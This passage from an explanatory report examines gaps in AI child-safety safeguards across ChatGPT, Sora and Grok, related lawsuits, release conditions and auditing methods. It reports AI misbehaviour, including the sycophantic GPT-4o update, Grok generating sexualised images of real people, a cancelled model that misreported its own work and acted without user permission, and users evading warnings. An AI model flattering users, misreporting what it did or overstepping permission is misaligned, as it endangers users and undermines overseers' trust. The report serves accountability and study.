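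The best argument for a lower threshold is that the company sees only part of the evidence. Police in Tumbler Ridge had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about the guns when they assessed the chats, which the police didn't know about. If reviewers must be confident that violence is imminent, they have to judge something they often can't see. A referral might have led the police to check on her again, although they had already intervened without preventing the attack.

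The courts may decide how much control OpenAI keeps over its referral threshold. The Gebala complaint relies on Tarasoff, a California precedent under which a therapist can have a duty to protect people a patient threatens. It argues that ChatGPT in effect practised therapy without a licence, and that OpenAI therefore had a similar duty. In November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing in part that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the court accepts that argument and no new law intervenes, the threshold will remain company policy, and OpenAI, which lowered it quietly, will be able to raise it again in the same way.

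## Gaps between products, models and updates

A company can have a safeguard working in one of its apps but not in another. Unlike an activation delay, this gap doesn't close if the user waits. A safeguard can also weaken after it is activated, because the company updates the model or because a conversation runs long.

### Why protections don't carry over

Where a safeguard applies depends on which part of the system it is built into. Parental alerts are tied to ChatGPT accounts, so another company's homework app has no linked parent to notify, even if it uses the same OpenAI model. The app's makers access the model through a programming interface and write their own system prompt, so any instructions about distressed users in ChatGPT's system prompt don't apply. OpenAI also planned to leave its text watermark off by default for customers who use this interface.

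Behaviour that a model learns in training is present in every product that uses that model, including other companies' apps, but not in older versions of the model. If a company trains its model in June to respond better to eating disorders but lets subscribers keep using the March version, those who do will still get the old responses.

Extending a text safeguard to voice and images takes separate work. A classifier for typed messages can't process speech until software transcribes it, and the transcript may leave out sounds such as crying. Image generators are often separate models with their own filters. Different teams may also build each product, and someone has to add every safeguard to every product, so six safeguards and five products require 30 additions.

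In each row below, a company could truthfully say that it had the safeguard, although some of its users did not.

| Safeguard | Product that had it | Product that lacked it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents about self-harm | ChatGPT | Sora | October 2025 |
| Hours of use set by a parent | ChatGPT | Sora | October 2025 |
| Subscription needed to make images | Grok on X | Standalone Grok app | 9 January 2026 |
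| Kids Mode | Grok's mobile app | Grok's website and Grok on X | Early 2026 |

A safeguard may fail to protect users even when a product has it. The news report *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’* reports Common Sense Media's finding that Grok produced sexually violent language with Kids Mode on. The organization tested teen accounts in the app, on the website and on X, and found unacceptable risks for under-18s.

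### Sora and ChatGPT

Sora was OpenAI's app for making videos from text prompts and sharing them. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "high" risk for teenagers and Sora "unacceptable" in assessments published on 23 October 2025.

Parents could reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT, control image generation, set hours and receive alerts. In Sora they could change only the personalised feed, continuous scrolling and direct messages. They couldn't see what their children were making or who had access to a child's "cameo", a recording of the child's face and voice that other people could put into their own videos. Sora also made videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders in a cheerful style, with no crisis resources.

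OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* lists some protections for teenagers in the app: limits on mature content, a feed designed for their age and a rule that adults couldn't start conversations with them. Parents managed Sora's direct messages through ChatGPT's parental controls. A parent who found settings for both products in one place might reasonably have assumed that the alerts covered both.

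A month later, the campaign group Ekō reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that teen accounts could generate videos of school shootings, self-harm and drug abuse. OpenAI's limits on mature content were supposed to cover teenagers, so these videos suggest that those limits failed. There was also no system for sending alerts about what a teenager was making.

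Some of ChatGPT's protections would have been hard to copy to Sora. A request for a video about self-harm might be for a school drama project, and a reviewer can learn much less about the user from it than from a long chat. But OpenAI could have shown a crisis line's number beside the video without knowing anything about the user. Sora has since closed, according to *Sora Shuts Down*, a blog post by BrightCanary, which sells child-safety software.

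### Grok on X and Grok elsewhere

People can use Grok through a phone app, at grok.com or on the social network X, where its account posts images publicly. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. By one estimate, at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

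On 8 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. The standalone Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the restriction applied to all users on X, including subscribers. X's statement about the account could be true even if the app still made such images.

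Several groups then tested Grok. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, compared images from X with those from Grok's own website and app in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). For Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine journalists submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, telling Grok that the subjects had not consented. Brazilian authorities made follow-up checks (Digital Watch, *X given deadline by Brazil to curb Grok sexualised outputs*). Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, ran a test for a court case (PPC Land, *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images*).

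| Test in 2026 | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 13–14 January | Images from the Grok account on X | Under 10% showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half in late December |
| Reuters, 14–16 January | The Grok chatbot | Sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts |
| AI Forensics, 19 January | 2,000 users' conversations with Grok | Most contained nudity or sexual activity |
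| Reuters, 27–28 January | The Grok chatbot | Sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts |
| Brazilian authorities, by 11 February | Grok | Users could still make sexualised deepfakes |
| Offlimits, 9 March | Grok | A sexualised video from a real person's photo |

The public account improved a great deal. AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, so much of the improvement seems to have come before X announced its new limits. The subscription rule reduced the number of images but wouldn't obviously change the share that showed people in minimal clothing, so X may have tightened the account's limits before announcing the change.

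The 2,000 conversations show that people were still getting sexual images, as Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports, but they don't show how often Grok refused. Reuters' tests are better evidence of this. Reuters' success rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent between the two rounds, but if nothing had changed, a gap that large would still occur by chance roughly one time in ten. Reuters said it couldn't tell whether the model, the policy or luck explained the fall.

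Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 attempts that produced no such image. In others, it didn't reply, gave a generic error or made a picture of somebody else, so some of these apparent refusals may have been technical faults. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or near-identical requests from the reporters.

People could also post the standalone app's output on X. Diciu reported for the British radio station LBC that in January, Guardian journalists used the app to turn photos of clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis, then posted the clips on X with no sign of moderation. To stop that, X would have needed to filter uploads as well as limit what its Grok account makes.

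xAI answered Reuters' detailed questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Its lawyers said more in Amsterdam, where Offlimits had taken the company to court. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* reports their claim that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January. A week after that date, Reuters still got sexualised images in two attempts out of three. The two accounts could be compatible if the reporters used the standalone app. xAI said its measures covered Grok inside X and at grok.com, and the court record was less clear about the app.

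The company also argued that it could not stop all abuse and that the court should not penalise it for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026). This argument is weak because rival chatbots refused the same requests, though it would be fair for a rare failure, since no filter is perfect. On 26 March the court ordered xAI and X to stop offering the undressing function because it still had reasonable doubt that they had made such images impossible. This is a strict standard, and a single successful test, such as the one on 9 March, can create that doubt.

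Regulators faced the same divisions between products. In February Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, said it could investigate the spread of these images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. British law covers sharing between users, search services and pornography. An image that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, generally falls outside the law unless it is pornographic or the user can share it with others on the service. The inquiry into X was still open in mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had also found a gap within X, where users who had not proved their age could, under certain conditions, see pornography behind the age gate. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it.

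In Brazil, X argued that its local subsidiary, its parent company and xAI were legally separate, and that regulators should treat the Grok account like any other user. Dias (2026), in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*, describes this as an attempt to limit legal exposure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, although she concludes that it was either part of X's service or a related system. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would have struggled to test every version of Grok.

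### How an update weakened a protection

An update can remove a protection from an app that people already use. OpenAI's earlier training had limited ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic, and the chatbot could then fuel a user's anger or urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals that shape the model. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal.

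To see how this can happen, suppose that training scores each answer as

(1 − w)P + wU,

where P is the main signal's score, U is the score from user ratings and w is the weight on those ratings. A man tells the chatbot that he will quit his job tonight to sell candles. A candid answer has P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, and a flattering one has P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. With w at 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With w at 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The switch happens at w = 0.375, although the main signal is still there and still prefers candour.

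OpenAI ran four kinds of checks that might have caught the problem.

| Check before launch | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|
| Tests on prepared sets of questions | Results generally looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers said the model felt "slightly off", but nobody flagged sycophancy |
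| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research hadn't yet become part of the launch process. Staff therefore had to weigh good results against a few testers' unease. They launched because users in the trial had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

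The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained this way will tend to be rated well, so the testers' doubts, which came from a different kind of evidence, mattered more.

OpenAI recognised the problem over the weekend after the launch. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many could be affected even in a weekend. Restoring the old model ended the problem, but a rollback also removes whatever the new version did better. If an update improves answers about eating disorders and weakens those about self-harm, rolling it back reverses both changes.

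On 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

A sycophancy test would catch this fault if it returned. Acting on testers' doubts, as OpenAI has committed to do, could catch faults that no test covers, but outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI does so, because they see the updates it launches and not the ones it stops. Protections also seem to have shifted between later versions. In 2026, Common Sense Media reported a drop in hotline referrals that may be an example, though OpenAI disputes the drop and a model update may not have caused it.

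### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That October, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled to keep appropriate boundaries in extended ones. Parents can't see this weakening in the settings, because every protection still shows as on.

A likely reason is that a chatbot bases each answer on the conversation so far. At the start, the company's instructions may make up most of the model's input. After two hours, nearly all of it is the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. Developers may also train and test models mostly on conversations much shorter than those a lonely teenager has over an evening.

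Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 is about 63 per cent. If the risk instead climbs steadily from 1 to 5 per cent over those 100 answers, the chance is about 95 per cent. To tell whether a safeguard is weakening, testers need to measure the failure rate at each point in the conversation, because the number of bad answers per conversation would rise with length in both cases.

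OpenAI describes its safety tests for major launches in public documents called system cards. A card that reported only how a model answers single messages could miss failures that appear later in long conversations. To detect them, testers would need to send the same crisis message at the start of some conversations and after 100 ordinary exchanges in others, then compare the answers. They would also have to repeat the comparison for each new model, since an improvement in one version might not survive the next update. Common Sense Media's 2026 tests used conversations of different lengths, but they can't replace this comparison because they measured parental alerts, and none arrived at any length.

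Safeguards outside the chatbot can help. A classifier that scores each message separately works as well on the three-hundredth message as on the third. But it may miss a danger that emerges only over many messages, so a company might run a second classifier that reads more of the conversation. Starting a new chat also clears most of the accumulated text, which is one argument for break reminders. It may not clear everything, because ChatGPT can use information from earlier chats, and OpenAI found that this memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse.

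## Commercial pressure and rules that tie launch to safeguards

OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite doubts from some of its own testers. A company may launch before a safeguard is ready, or delay adding one to a product already on sale, because it has a launch date to meet or a competitor to beat. The safeguard may also drive users away, require expensive computing and reviewers, or create legal trouble, and sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for it. Much of the public evidence comes from people suing OpenAI, so it matters whether a claim rests on a company document, a former employee's statement, press reporting or only the plaintiffs' word.

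### The testing of GPT-4o

Adam Raine's parents allege that Sam Altman moved up the original release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, eleven months before Adam's death. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Altman learned Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, chose 13 May for GPT-4o, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into one week.

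The lawyers attribute the one-week figure to press reports, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm it. They also quote people who worked at OpenAI. An unnamed employee said staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work as "rushed and not very solid". These statements are better evidence than a plaintiff's inference, but the lawyers don't present them as sworn testimony. They name no source for the claim that Altman personally overruled the safety staff.

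The most specific evidence about the tests comes from an OpenAI document, the system card for GPT-5. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages. In conversations with several exchanges, its score was 73.5 per cent. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages. If so, the length of the testing matters less than the lawsuit suggests. Months of single-message tests would have kept producing perfect scores, while a week of longer conversations might have exposed the problem. (If the longer tests also used harder questions, conversation length explains only part of the drop.)

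### The self-harm instructions

The family also alleges that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm to keep people using it. The wording comes from OpenAI's own guidelines, and Time quotes some of the same passages.

| Date of guidelines | Instructions on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; don't encourage or enable self-harm; don't "change or quit the conversation" |
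| 12 February 2025 | Similar advice, but under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The documents show that the instructions changed, but not that every change made users less safe. The family reads the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The reply "I can't answer that" does little to protect a boy who writes that he wants to die, and a response that keeps him talking and gives him a crisis line's number could be better. But if he keeps asking about methods, the chatbot may need to end the conversation, which the later instructions ruled out. The family alleges that OpenAI made the changes to increase engagement.

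The dates of the guidelines also don't show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed, because new guidelines don't affect users until OpenAI trains a model to follow them or changes its system prompt. The family says Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and links this increase to the February revision. To support that link, they would need to show that the model he was using changed in February. OpenAI's training records and version history could show whether it did.

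OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied ChatGPT caused the death and said it had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. According to The Decoder, its lawyers argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports the company's statement that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. The test plans and results from spring 2024 would show what that testing covered and whether OpenAI had cut any of it.

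No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that it is unsettled whether product liability law applies, because OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. OpenAI also invokes Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

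### Lost usage and running costs

In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened*, Altman wrote that mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without mental health problems, and that OpenAI could now relax them in most cases. This is good evidence that the company weighed the effect on these users, but it doesn't show how many people, if any, stopped using ChatGPT. In the watermark survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to The Wall Street Journal's 2024 report, though people often don't do what they say they will in surveys.

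The evidence on computing shortages comes mainly from Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the safety of far more capable future systems. After resigning in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI had pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research. Leike's team did research and did not run ChatGPT's classifiers, so his statement doesn't show that a shortage of computing delayed a consumer safeguard.

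There is even less evidence about the cost of human review. According to the internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people. This suggests that xAI spent little on safety staff, but it doesn't show whether the company was trying to save money or struggling to hire.

### Legal exposure

Lawsuits can lead a company to introduce a safeguard sooner. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules, which let users override the guidance against medical advice but not the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. Copyright holders were already suing OpenAI, which may explain why it was stricter about their work. Another possible reason is that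 a copied song lyric is much easier to recognise than dangerous medical advice. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

A company might also delay a safeguard for fear that plaintiffs will cite it as an admission that the old version was unsafe. California's evidence law reduces this fear by barring plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence. But the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which the Raines have also made. The court reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't forgo an improvement, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep evidence out of one case. That reasoning seems even stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

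Delaying safeguards also carries a growing legal risk. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of putting profits ahead of safety and seeking civil penalties. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

### Who makes the decision

A safeguard can stall when both the safety team and another department have a say in it. At OpenAI, the evidence for this is a disputed allegation. On 2 September 2026, people present at the Tumbler Ridge school shooting filed 30 new complaints. They allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact the police. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they also allege that the global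 affairs team's head, Chris Lehane, and Altman approve decisions about referrals.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that political or public relations factors played any role. His statement did not identify who made the decision. OpenAI could publish which position has the final say on referrals and who can overrule it without revealing anything about the users involved.

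### Making the launch wait

A release condition is a rule that a model or feature may not launch until a named safeguard is in place. Without one, a company can sell a product while its safeguard is late, and users bear most of the risk. Because a release condition makes the company lose sales each day the safeguard is late, managers have a strong reason to finish it, but also a reason to accept a weak safeguard as adequate or decide that the rule doesn't apply.

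OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company not to release a model rated "high" risk in any covered area until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework with the policy Anthropic had before February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI that automates AI research |
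| What had to wait for safeguards | Release at the "high" level, and further development at the "critical" level | Release, and if necessary further training |
| When tests were inconclusive | Leaders decided, with advice from an internal safety group | Anthropic had to act as if the model was dangerous |
| If a competitor launched without safeguards | OpenAI could lower its own requirements | Anthropic could lower its own requirements |

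Anthropic applied its rule for inconclusive tests when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company hadn't established whether the model needed the stricter safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic therefore launched the model with stronger security against theft and with classifiers that check conversations for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers were active at launch, so ordinary users never had Opus 4 without them.

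According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The argument for this is that a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards. But leading AI companies are often close together, so a promise to pause only when far ahead may rarely apply, and it doesn't bind the company when commercial pressure is strongest.

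### GPT-5 and biological weapons

OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse show that a company can meet a release condition with safeguards that still let some misuse through. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had labelled GPT-5 "potentially high-risk" during internal testing. According to Business Today's summary of the report, researchers had found that people without advanced scientific training could use the model to get answers about biological hazards.

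Some ChatGPT users later asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. The safeguards blocked most of these requests, but some users got step-by-step answers that someone with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It reportedly chose not to use much stricter filters because they might also block health researchers and other scientists. The summary doesn't give the number of dangerous answers, and the answers don't prove that anyone could have used them to build a weapon.

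The concern about researchers is reasonable, since a vaccine scientist and a poisoner may ask about the same toxin. But it's a better reason to exempt researchers from strict filters than to loosen the filters for the general public. OpenAI could verify researchers and give them wider access, which its framework already mentions as a possible safeguard. Verification would still burden students and independent scientists, who may have no institution to vouch for them. That burden seems less harmful than giving the most dangerous instructions to anyone with an account.

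### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's safety framework also required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

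OpenAI answered that the rule applies only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown this ability in tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch, and that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently.

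OpenAI handled uncertainty in opposite ways in the same launch. According to its safety report, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" level in cybersecurity but assumed so as a precaution. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked it. If OpenAI had assumed long-range autonomy as a precaution too, even its own reading of the rule would have required the extra safeguards.

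The dispute has legal consequences because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Violations can lead to fines of millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning OpenAI's misalignment safeguards, this time for models used at large scale inside the company.

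The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims a wider pattern of companies setting aside safety commitments that conflict with a launch. Because the group looks for broken promises, it will find more of them than launches that companies quietly delayed, so its cases can't show how often the rules work.

### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on tasks too easily. But it had become less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) takes these details from a Wall Street Journal report based partly on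 an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

Jain described the problem as a trade-off, since a model trained to persist when it meets an obstacle may also persist when it should stop and ask. The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic had also improved one behaviour while worsening another. OpenAI launched that update anyway and withdrew it within days, but this time the company acted before customers had the model.

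The cancellation is evidence that safety findings can stop a planned launch, even when competitors are releasing models every few weeks. It's weaker evidence that release conditions work, because Pearl doesn't mention a written rule that required OpenAI to cancel. The company may have used its judgement, or decided that a model which misreports its own work would sell badly. Judging by its version number, the model also seems to have been a modest update to GPT-6, so OpenAI would lose less by cancelling it than by cancelling a new flagship.

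### Whether release conditions cover self-harm

Both companies wrote their frameworks for catastrophes. OpenAI's April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week would be involved in 52 deaths in a year, but no single incident would come near that threshold.

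OpenAI has looser commitments on everyday harms. After the sycophancy episode, it promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it said it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Neither commitment includes a published score that a model must reach, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has broken either commitment.

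Some families want courts to impose conditions instead. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, are seeking restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, allege that ChatGPT advised him on combining drugs. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that they asked a court to pause the release of ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload medical records and get personalised advice.

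A badly designed release condition for self-harm could leave users with a less safe model. For example, if a company required a score of 95 per cent in long crisis conversations, the rule would prevent it from replacing a model that scored 73.5 per cent with one that scored 85. For updates, it would be better to require that a new model do at least as well as the one it replaces, with a deadline for reaching 95 per cent.

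A fixed minimum makes more sense for a new product, because there is no older version to protect, but its effect still depends on what people do while they wait. In January 2026 OpenAI said that 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about healthcare. If a court paused ChatGPT Health, most of them would probably keep asking the ordinary chatbot, so the court's condition would protect them only if it also covered the ordinary chatbot's answers.

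## How companies, outside testers and regulators check that protections work

A release condition applies at launch, but a safeguard can stop working at any time afterward. Someone has to check for failures, because parents may not notice when their alerts stop working. Most parents never receive an alert even when the system works.

### Design and operation

Under AS 2201, the standard for auditing the financial controls of US listed companies, an auditor considers whether a control would do its job if competent people carried it out as written. The auditor also tests the control's operating effectiveness by checking whether it worked as designed in practice and whether the people running it had the necessary authority and skill.

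A parental alert that is supposed to arrive within an hour can fail a test of its design or of its operation. If the company's reviewers work only from nine to five, the design is at fault, because an alert about a message sent at midnight will be late even if everyone follows the procedure. If the procedure calls for a night reviewer who doesn't turn up, the operation is at fault.

An activation delay is usually part of a safeguard's design. If a company designs parental alerts to start three hours after a parent and child link their accounts, an auditor could truthfully report that the alerts operated effectively all year. But a mother whose son wrote to the chatbot ninety minutes after linking would have received no alert. To catch this problem, the auditor has to assess whether the three-hour delay is acceptable.

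Auditors test controls over a period because a control may work on the day they visit and fail a week later. Under SOC 2, a scheme that many software companies use to reassure business customers, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. In the invented case of the mother who gave a phone number but no email address, a fault blocked her alerts for 21 days. An auditor who tested an account like hers on one random day of the year would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding the fault.

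An auditor who reads records instead should sample from the alerts that reviewers approved, because the list of alerts that parents received omits any that went missing. Even then, if 6 per cent of parents gave only a phone number, about one approved alert in 290 went missing over the year. A sample of 25 would have an 8 per cent chance of including one.

AS 2201 also ranks types of evidence. Asking staff is the weakest and isn't enough alone. Watching them work is better, inspecting documents is better still, and repeating the control oneself is usually the strongest. Common Sense Media's testers relied on the weakest type when they confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT's teen features had launched.

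### Four checks for a safeguard that has stopped working

The easiest check is a table of every safeguard in every product, country, subscription and app version. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* publicly lists protections by product. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, safe search is on by default for teenagers and hides explicit links. In Sora, continuous scrolling was off by default for them. Parents can learn from the list what each product is meant to do, but to find a broken safeguard, the company also needs a list of what each product is actually doing. Its software could compile that list every night from the live feature flags.

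Suppose engineers turn off parental alerts on Android one Friday to fix a crash and forget to turn them back on. The next inventory would show "off" instead of "on", and staff would know by Saturday morning. But an inventory would not reveal a fault that leaves the flag on. For example, after a bad update, a classifier might run on every message but score them all as harmless.

Test accounts would catch the problem with that classifier. Staff create a fictional teenager with a linked fictional parent, send a message that should trigger an alert, and check whether it reaches the parent's inbox. This tests the whole chain, including any parts missing from the inventory. But each account tests only one combination of phone, country and contact details. If a fault affects 10 per cent of accounts and the company tests one randomly configured account a day, it has a 96 per cent chance of finding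 the fault within 30 days. Finding it would take ten days on average, and affected families would get no alerts during that time.

Outside testers use the same method. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says that its researchers use child or teen accounts where they can, with the protections turned on. They often send the same prompt several times because a chatbot's answers vary. Before they start, they formally ask the company for information, and they finish the assessment whether or not it replies. They currently expect a product to detect at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures, a demanding standard they set because a miss can be fatal.

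A company can also compare the alerts reviewers approved with the alerts parents received. The figures below are for an invented month in which the phone-number fault was active.

| Parent's contact details | Alerts approved | Alerts delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Email only | 520 | 517 |
| Email and phone | 420 | 419 |
| Phone only | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 936 |

Breaking down the alerts by contact details reveals the fault immediately. A manager who looked only at the total would see that 94 per cent of alerts had arrived and might blame spam filters for the rest.

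This comparison of flags with alerts covers every real case that the system flagged, and needs no invented messages. But if the classifier breaks, flags and alerts both drop to zero and nothing appears to be missing, so staff should also watch the number of flags. A service that normally raises about 100 flags a day would vary by ten or so from day to day, so staff should investigate a day with only 50.

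Reading randomly selected unflagged chats would be a slow way to find what the classifier missed. In the earlier example of a million chats, the classifier missed ten dangerous ones among the about 990,000 it didn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 99,000 chats to find one. Test accounts are much more efficient because the testers know which messages are dangerous.

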